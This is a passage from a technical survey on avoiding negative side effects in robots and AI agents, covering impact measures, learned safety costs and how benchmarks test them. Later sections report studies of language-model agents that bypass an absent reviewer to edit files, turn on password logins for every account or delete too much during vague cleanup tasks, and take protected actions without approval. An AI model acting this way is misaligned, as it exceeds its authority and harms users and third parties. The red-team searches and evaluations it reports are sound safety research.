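In one test, a robot pushed a box across a rug. Dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild harm, and dirtying more counted as severe. A controller with eight nodes, learned from 75 labelled runs, classified 91% of new runs correctly. With a slack of 20%, the resulting policy caused no harm in 10,000 simulated runs, but with 15% the planner found no solution. In a driving task, where harm depended partly on the share of the route on which the car drove fast through puddles, a slack of 15% was enough to avoid all harm.

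The ranked planner caused harm in at least 94% of runs in both tasks. It also failed when harm depended on single actions, because of how it divides the slack, so the comparison overstates the value of memory. The controller also relied on its designers to specify which features to track, such as puddles and speed, and on training labels that were all correct.

### Harm that several robots cause together

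Robots that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, people can get past one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor, but several doing so at once block it. A penalty for blocking the corridor depends on all the robots, but each robot plans its own route.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the joint penalty among the robots. A central monitor takes the penalty $R$ for the present situation and asks how low it could have been if only robot $i$ had acted differently, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. Call that value $R_i^{\min}$, and let $R^*$ be the largest possible penalty. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot $i$ receives

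$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R^* + R - R_i^{\min}\big).$$

Suppose two robots block the corridor, and $R = R^* = 10$. Robot A could have carried a small shelf, which would have reduced the penalty to 4. Robot B had no alternative. Then $b_A = 8$ and $b_B = 5$, so A receives 6.2 of the penalty and B receives 3.8. Each robot can now plan alone, and A has more reason than B to change its plan. B still receives a sizeable share, although it could not have reduced the penalty.

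These shares describe only the robots' original plans, and new plans may cause harm somewhere else, so the researchers trained a model to predict each robot's share in other situations. In a test with two real robots carrying pretend chemical samples past coral, the proportion of harmful states fell from 40.3% to 10.3%, on a map where some harm was unavoidable. An older way of assigning blame, which compares the joint penalty with what it would have been had one robot acted differently, lowered the proportion only to 38.9%.

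In simulations with up to 100 robots, the method also reduced harm when only the half of the robots most to blame changed their plans. Planning for 100 robots took about 6 minutes in the underwater task and nearly 5 hours in a simulated kitchen. The method requires a monitor that already has the joint penalty, which people would have to specify or teach. It also assumes that no robot's movements affect another's ability to do its task.

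### Moving the vase

The owner could also move the vase. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turn this into a procedure:

1. The robot plans for its task and shows the person a few sample runs.
2. The person estimates the harm. If it is tolerable, the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change to the environment with the greatest benefit, meaning the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change.
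4. The robot plans again. If it can no longer complete its task within the slack, the person undoes the change and tries another.

If the owner loses 1 by moving the vase and this prevents a penalty of 10, the net benefit is 9, and the robot still takes 6 steps. Moving the vase works even if it stands in the only passage, where learning alone can't help. The robot also doesn't need a concept of a vase, which matters when its model leaves out whatever determines the harm.

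In a simulated box-pushing task with 24 possible changes, at most five sample runs were enough to choose a change that prevented the harm. Trying three sufficiently different changes worked about as well as trying all 24. In a driving task with up to 300 cars, changing the roads became more attractive as traffic grew, because filling one pothole helps every car that uses the road, while feedback has to reach each car separately.

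Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car, and analysed 180 responses for each. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 92.5% said they would fit a pothole sensor to the car. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. The questions were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to rearrange a room every time their robot gets a new task.

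### What a robot can work out without feedback

Some planners avoid side effects without asking anyone, by subtracting a measure of the robot's impact from its reward. Most measure impact by comparing the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing.

Relative reachability, the 2019 method of Krakovna and colleagues, measures which states the robot has made harder to reach. In its simplest form, the penalty is

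$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(0,\ \rho(b,x) - \rho(s,x)\big),$$

where $b$ is the baseline state and $\rho(s,x)$ is 1 if the robot can reach state $x$ from state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a state records the robot's cell and whether the vase is intact. Breaking the vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Nobody had to mention the vase. But somebody still has to choose a weight, and if the penalty counts once, the robot takes the detour only when that weight exceeds 8.

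Emptying a bin can bring the same penalty, if the robot can't get the rubbish back, even though the owner wants it done.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues in 2020, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalises changes in its ability to achieve them:

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{do nothing})\big|.$$

$Q_i$ is the return the robot could still earn if it pursued goal $i$ after the action. If one goal is to carry the vase to the window, breaking the vase brings a penalty because the robot can no longer achieve that goal. Picking up a key that opens a cupboard also brings a penalty, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains discourages the robot from acquiring more power than it needs, but it can also discourage useful preparation.

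In another 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward the robot for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This can give it a reason to interfere with people. If the owner is about to throw away an old box, the robot could stop her so that future tasks with the box remain possible. The researchers therefore count only tasks that would still have been possible if the robot had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

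All these measures depend on what the robot itself can do. A robot that can climb over a box in a doorway loses nothing by leaving it there, but its owner may be unable to get through. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) reward a robot for the returns that others can expect after it has finished. In a simulated kitchen, a robot that ignored the next cook left the fridge open, and the remaining ingredients spoiled. A robot that preserved its own future abilities closed the door, as did one that considered the next cook. When the robot and the next cook had different abilities, considering the next cook sometimes worked better. In most of these tests the robot knew exactly what the next cook valued, but in practice someone would have to tell it.

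The robot may be able to infer part of that information from the room itself. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds their environment. The example of the spotless carpet beside the path uses the same reasoning. If the owner has crossed the room once and the vase is intact, the robot can compare how likely an intact vase is under different vase penalties. At $\beta = 1$, an owner with a vase penalty of 10 goes round the vase with probability 0.998, and one who doesn't care does so with probability 0.018. The intact vase therefore favours a penalty of 10 over no penalty by about 55 to 1.

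The inference fails if the vase arrived this morning and nobody has crossed the room since. The robot needs to know roughly how long people have been there and what they could have changed. It also learns little about harms that only a robot could cause, since people never had to avoid them.

Feedback adds information about which changes people welcome, and it can show how much a harm matters. With one answer, a person can tell the robot to empty the bin without breaking the vase. But feedback covers only what people have seen and what the learner can generalise from it, whereas an impact measure applies even to the first vase the robot encounters. A sensible combination would use an impact measure where the robot has no feedback and let people's answers overrule it.

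### Favours between language-model agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026) tested versions of these controls on agents that write code. Two agents with separate tasks share a repository. One needs a change to a file the other owns, and a reviewer is supposed to approve such changes. When the reviewer is unavailable, the owner can still edit the file as a favour. The obvious edit breaks an absent team's work, but a safe alternative always exists.

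Telling agents to edit only what their own task required worked like blocking an action. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to none, but the agents that needed help completed none of their tasks. Telling agents only to send their requests to the reviewer left favours on 61% of tasks, because owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. The share of favours that did harm stayed at about 44%.

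The researchers then tried to reduce the harm without forbidding favours. One version penalised agents for harming the absent team. Two others reported errors after the edits, either by listing all the recently edited files or by identifying the code responsible. The study gives percentages for 200 tasks per condition, which correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
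|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Report listing edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Report identifying the code | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty reduced cooperation to favours on only 70.5% of tasks, but it prevented about as much harm as the more precise report (34 harmful favours against 36). Agents gave more harmless help with the reports. An agent that knows which edit broke a service can help in another way, while an agent facing only a penalty can also avoid it by refusing to help.

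All these comparisons used one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs per condition. In the main experiments, favours by Claude-Sonnet-5.5 did harm at most 1.4% of the time without these controls, so the benefit depends on the model. The reports also arrive only after an edit has broken something. This is acceptable for code, where a team can undo the edit, but not for irreversible harm.

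## How the methods are tested

Researchers who study learned safety costs mostly run the same kind of experiment, in which a program stands in for the person:

1. They choose a simulator that already computes a cost, such as 1 for each step on which a robot touches an obstacle, and hide that cost from the learner.
2. A program that can see the cost answers the learner's queries. It might call a run acceptable if the total cost is at most 25, or pick the run with the lower total.
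3. The learner fits a cost to these answers and trains a policy on it.
4. The researchers test the policy and record its reward and its hidden cost.
5. They compare it with an oracle, an agent trained on the hidden cost itself.

The oracle is an agent that receives the true cost, so its results show how much of a failure comes from training the policy rather than from learning the cost. In the twelve tasks that Low and colleagues used to test TraCeS, the main oracle exceeded the cost limit of 25 in five, and TraCeS exceeded it in none. TraCeS was safer partly because its target was for 90% of runs to be acceptable, while the oracle only had to keep its average cost under the limit. TraCeS's estimate of the cost can't be more accurate than the true cost, so a low cost in these tests can reflect a more cautious target as well as accurate learning.

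The reported gap between a method and its oracle also depends on how researchers average their results. Chirra and colleagues compared the average of six training attempts with RLSF against the oracle's single best attempt, which makes RLSF look worse than it is. Low and colleagues used averages for both their method and the oracle.

### Reward, average cost and violations

Task reward and average cost have to be interpreted together, because a robot that stands still is usually safe and one that ignores obstacles often earns the most reward. Even together, the two measures can miss much of how a robot behaves.

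In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot has to move forward without going too fast. Eight policies trained with TraCeS from different random starting points had an average cost of 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Because that average is below the limit of 25, Low and colleagues count TraCeS as meeting it. If the costs follow a normal distribution, a newly trained policy has a 41% chance of exceeding the limit, and about three of the eight probably did. The average is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 27.

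RLSF's result for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is a clearer case. Its average cost of 20.4 is also under the limit, but the standard deviation is 44.2. Costs can't be negative, so at least one policy must have been far over the limit. For example, the figures would fit seven policies with costs near 4 and one with a cost above 100.

Each policy's cost is itself an average over 100 test runs, so it doesn't show how often the policy breaks the limit. A policy with a cost of 24 in every run never breaks it, while a policy with a cost of 0 in 60% of runs and 60 in the rest has the same average but breaks the limit in 40% of runs. Reporting the share of runs over the limit would separate these two policies, but it wouldn't distinguish a run with a cost of 26 from one with a cost of 260.

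Some papers report the share of steps that violate the constraint instead. A rate of 1.9% in runs of 500 steps averages about ten steps per run. The robot could be briefly crossing a boundary in every run, or spending 95 steps out of bounds in one run out of ten.

### Counting the labels

Papers report the number of labels to show how much human work a method needs, but they count different things. Low and colleagues count the labelled runs used while the policy trains, and each run can have dozens of labels. Their count also leaves out the labelled data they used to train TraCeS and RLSF beforehand. When they skipped this earlier training in four tasks, TraCeS still met the limit but earned less reward. In one task, the reward fell from 2,372 to 1,935.

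The spacing of the labels also matters. With 1,000 labelled runs in Walker2d, the average cost of TraCeS rose from 22.6 with a label every 20 steps to 29.6, over the limit, with a label every 40 steps.

Li and colleagues count queries instead, each of which covers two runs. If each query took 40 seconds, a person would need 222 hours to answer the 20,000 queries used per task. Hours of human time would be easier to compare across papers than labels, runs or queries, but there are no such hours to measure when a program gives the answers.

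### Comparing the learned cost with the true one

Researchers can also test the learned cost directly. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of new answers that the cost predicts correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the costs, so an accurate cost can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit, as happened with the plain Bradley–Terry model in the Button task.

To compare sizes, Li and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. For equal numbers of true costs $c$ and learned costs $\hat c$, it amounts to sorting both lists and comparing them entry by entry:

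$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_{(i)} - \hat c_{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

In the earlier example, where nine runs had a true cost of 10 and the tenth had a learned cost of 40 instead of 200, the distance is $160/\sqrt{10} \approx 51$. But the formula ignores which run has which cost, so a model that assigns 200 to a harmless run and 10 to the dangerous one has a distance of zero.

In three navigation tasks, the method with the smaller distance also ended closer to the cost limit. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the distance explains how well a policy meets the limit. Their driving results fit this explanation less well, because on a blocked road PbCRL and plain Bradley–Terry had almost equal distances (5.9 and 6.0), yet only PbCRL stayed within the limit. Closeness to the limit is also an odd measure of safety, because it treats a cost 10 below the limit as no better than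 a cost 10 above it.

For rewards, researchers have distances that ignore differences with no effect on the best policy. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes "shaping" terms, which, for example, pay a robot for stepping towards a door and charge it the same for stepping back. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over many steps:

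$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC can compare rewards on physically impossible steps, where a learned reward may be meaningless. To address this, Wulfe and colleagues added a model of the environment in 2022 to keep the comparison closer to possible steps. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues introduced the STARC distances, which give an upper and a lower bound on how much an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward.

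These distances work less well for costs. EPIC ignores scale because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but whether a policy meets a cost limit depends on the scale of the cost. If the learned cost is exactly half the true cost, the EPIC distance is zero, yet a policy that keeps its learned cost at 25 has a true cost of 50.

### New bodies and human ratings

If a learned cost also works for a different robot, it has probably captured something about the surroundings rather than one robot's habits. Chirra and colleagues tested this in the Circle task by transferring their learned cost from the Point robot to Doggo. Doggo broke the constraint on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost and 0.63% with the true cost, but its reward was also lower with the transferred cost (2.0 compared with 2.7).

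Such a test is demanding only if the second robot is competent, because a robot that reaches few goals visits fewer of the places where a learned cost could be wrong. In the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of only 1.5 even with the true cost, while the Point robot earned about 26.

Researchers can also ask participants how hard the teaching was and how much they trust the result. Participants in Anand and Saisubramanian's robot-arm study taught for an hour, which is too short to show whether people would tire of the questions after a month. In controlled experiments on tasks with objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. The effect did not appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion. A low trust rating may therefore come from correcting mistakes, which draws attention to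 them, rather than from poor performance.

### The test beds

The oldest tests for side effects are small grids. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017, gives the agent a visible reward and scores it on a hidden one. In the side-effects game, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Researchers can work out the right behaviour exactly, but they can test only for the harm that the designers built in.

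SafeLife (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses larger worlds based on the Game of Life, where patterns of cells appear and disappear by fixed rules even if the agent does nothing. To identify the changes the agent caused, SafeLife compares the world with a simulation of the same world without the agent. A comparison with the starting state would also include changes the agent didn't cause. The program generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them.

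Most work on learned costs uses Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots. In its Goal task, a robot drives to a target among vases and marked hazards, and a new target appears each time it arrives, until 1,000 steps have passed. The Push task adds a box that the robot has to move, and Button adds moving obstacles and wrong buttons. Each collision adds a cost of 1, as does each step above a speed limit in the walking and running tasks.

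These tasks are physically difficult, but the safety rule is simple and the robot's sensors measure what it needs to know, such as the distance to nearby obstacles. The driving simulator that Li and colleagues use also supplies the position, speed and acceleration of surrounding cars. These tests therefore leave out a central difficulty with side effects, which is that the learner may have to discover that its inputs omit whatever makes an action harmful.

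Researchers also choose the cost limit, which affects the results. Li and colleagues set limits between 5 and 40 for their six Safety Gymnasium tasks, and PbCRL's average cost was within the limit in all of them. When they used a limit of 20 for every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it in two, with costs of 20.3 and 20.7. When the limit in Push dropped from 35 to 20, even the oracle's reward fell from 4.8 to 1.8.

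Liu and colleagues published a benchmark in 2023 for methods that infer constraints from demonstrations. Its tasks involve simulated robots and highway driving based on recordings of real traffic, and the demonstrations come from agents trained to respect the constraint. It measures how often a policy breaks the constraint and how much reward the policy earns before its first violation. Researchers need both measures because an agent that crashes near the end of a run can score almost as well on the second as one that never crashes. No method was reliable in every task, including VICRL, which the same paper introduced.

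### How well simulated answers stand in for people

Low and colleagues ran one small test with human labels. A person watched a simulated half-cheetah and marked whether it fell over within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs, with no task reward, and the researchers repeated this three times. The person then judged ten new runs from each policy without knowing which method had produced them.

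The half-cheetah stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS (66.7%), 15 with RLSF (50.0%) and 10 with the simple baseline (33.3%). The averages and standard deviations imply that the three TraCeS policies succeeded in 90%, 60% and 50% of runs, and the three RLSF policies in 60%, 50% and 40%. The ranges overlap, so the difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance. The question put to the labeller also had a factual answer that a program could have supplied. The study shows that TraCeS can learn from a person's labels, but it doesn't test the kind of judgement that motivates the method, such as whether a swerve was justified.

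Larger human studies mostly do not test whether an agent can learn safety constraints over long runs. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to learn rewards, and the crowdworkers in Safe RLHF judged single replies. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on those crowdworkers' judgments and used another language model as the judge. A version trained only to be helpful, without a cost model, won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons against the starting model, so part of a good harmlessness score on this data does not come from learning a cost.

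More often, researchers imitate human error by reversing some of the program's answers. Li and colleagues state that PbCRL assumes error-free feedback, but they also tested how errors affect the learned costs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance (lower is better) in the Goal task.

| Answers reversed | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
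| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

Reversing one answer in ten removes most of the lead that PbCRL has over a plain model when every answer is correct. With three in ten reversed, PbCRL does no better than the plain model. These figures describe the learned cost, not the policy, so they don't show whether the robot would still stay within the limit.

TraCeS held up fairly well with one label in ten reversed, but with one in five reversed, its average cost on Hopper reached 49, almost twice the limit. Random reversals are probably easier to learn from than human mistakes. Low and colleagues reverse each checkpoint's label separately, so a run with 50 checkpoints still has about 40 correct labels at the highest error rate. A person who fails to notice a violation is likely to mislabel every later checkpoint in that run, and may miss the same kind of violation in the next run. People can also become stricter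 over time, which Low and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for their method.

In their work on interventions, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether their simulated human ranked methods in the same order as real people did. Studies of learned costs need a similar check.

### One method, two verdicts

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning report very different results for RLSF. Low and colleagues found it competitive, and in Walker2d it earned more reward than the oracle with almost no safety cost. In tests by Li and colleagues, it was so cautious that it hardly completed some tasks. The table lists their results beside those from the original RLSF paper, with each pair of figures giving the reward and the average cost.

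| Task | Tested by | Cost limit | RLSF | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Low and colleagues | 25 | 2,798; 0.3 | 2,682; 10.3 |
| Walker2d | Li and colleagues | 5 | 2,415; 3.7 | 3,057; 4.9 |
| Half-cheetah | Low and colleagues | 25 | 2,469; 0.5 | 3,008; 2.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Li and colleagues | 5 | 2,084; 3.3 | 2,619; 4.8 |
| Goal | Chirra and colleagues | 40 | 24.7; 35.1 | 26.2; 34.2 |
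| Goal | Li and colleagues | 20 | 5.8; 8.2 | 23.5; 20.7 |

The two conference papers report largely similar results on the tasks they share. RLSF earned about 80% of the oracle's reward with the half-cheetah in both papers. In Walker2d, it earned 79% in one and slightly more than the oracle in the other. The bad results come from Goal, Push and Button, which Low and colleagues didn't test.

The most likely explanation is the length of the labelled segments, since RLSF gives every step the label of its segment. In the speed-limit tasks, sharing a label does little harm because fast steps differ clearly from slow ones and a safe run contains only slow ones. In Goal, where contact with obstacles is brief, Chirra and colleagues labelled every step. Li and colleagues used longer segments, to which they attribute RLSF's caution.

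In Goal, RLSF's learned cost averaged 89.5, while the true cost was 8.2 and the limit was 20. Because the learned cost stayed above the limit, Lagrangian training kept pushing the robot to give up reward to lower its cost, even though the true cost was already below the limit.

The meaning of the labels may also have contributed. RLSF is designed for labels that mark a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, but Low and colleagues gave it labels that changed only once a run's total cost had passed 25. An acceptable run can then contain an unsafe step, so RLSF can no longer guarantee that the learned cost is never too low. This could explain why it exceeded the limit in CarCircle1. Software differences are a less likely cause, because both teams used the code that Chirra and colleagues released.

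Both verdicts are valid, but each depends on labels that suit some methods better than others. A fairer test in Goal would include labels for every step and count the extra human work against RLSF.

### Harm by computer-use agents

Side effects also arise when language-model agents operate a computer, clicking and typing to carry out a user's ordinary request. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for cases where such an agent does something unsafe that the user didn't want, although neither the request nor anything on the screen was malicious. In one case, a user asked for a restricted account on a server, and the agent turned on password logins for every account.

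Harm of this kind is rare and ordinary tasks would seldom reveal it, so the researchers searched for it. They started from 66 tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark. A language model proposed a plausible harm and slightly reworded the request to make that harm more likely. If the agent stayed safe, the model analysed what had happened and reworded the request again, up to ten times. Other models rejected any wording that was unrealistic or directly asked for the harm.

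The table shows how many of these searches ended in harm, as judged by a language model.

| Agent | System tasks: searches | Ended in harm | Tasks across several apps: searches | Ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 109 | 72.5% | 194 | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 136 | 81.6% | 171 | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60 | 85.0% | 60 | 86.7% |

These percentages don't measure how often an agent will harm users. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five attempts with the original wording, and most successful searches needed at least one further rewording. But the results show that a harmless trial of one wording is weak evidence that similar requests are safe. Vague requests to "clean up", for example, led agents to delete too much.

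The comparison between agents is also less clear than it looks, because the Opus figures come from a smaller random sample and the researchers did not remove tasks that already caused harm with the original wording.

Three researchers checked samples of the automatic judge's verdicts. They confirmed 79.5% of the harms it reported and agreed with 98% of its "no harm" verdicts. The judge was less reliable in some of the most serious cases. Among 30 high-risk searches on system tasks with Opus, it reported harm in 28, and people confirmed 17 of those.

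Jones and colleagues then gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests led to harm at least once. If every request carried the same risk, the highest figure would correspond to about a 23% chance of harm per attempt. The weaknesses are therefore not specific to one model, though all these agents are older than those in use at the end of 2026.

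### Whether agents ask for permission

An agent that is unsure whether an action is acceptable could ask a person. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents work with a person who can answer questions, comment on drafts or authorise actions. The benchmark has 397 tasks in six areas, including customer service, coding and research. In one task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. When the agent had no person to ask, it kept the business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission.

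In 35 of the tasks, the agent needs a person's approval before it takes a protected action. Wu and colleagues ran these tasks with GPT-4.1 and varied what the person could do:

| What the person could do | Tasks without an unauthorised protected action |
|---|---|
| Answer questions only | 51% |
| Comment on the agent's work only | 54% |
| Authorise or block actions only | 100% |
| All three | 97% |

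When communication with a person was limited to questions or comments, the agent still took a protected action without approval in almost half of the tasks. Explicit authorisation nearly eliminated these unapproved actions, and the difference between 97% and 100% is a single task. This measure doesn't require the agent to finish its task, so an agent that did nothing would also score 100%.

A high safety score also doesn't mean the agent knows when to ask, since it could ask about everything. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model rate whether each request for authorisation was well timed and whether the action warranted it. In coding tasks, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.15 when it worked with the person as an equal partner, and 0.17 when the person took the lead. A person who has to approve many trivial actions may stop reading the requests carefully, and the safety score would not reflect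 that.

GPT-4.1 also played both the person and the judge in these tests. People checked a sample of the scenarios but didn't do the tasks with the agents. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person three different personalities in each area while keeping the tasks and the agent the same. The success rate varied by 22 percentage points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but by less than 7 in customer service for shops, phone companies and airlines.
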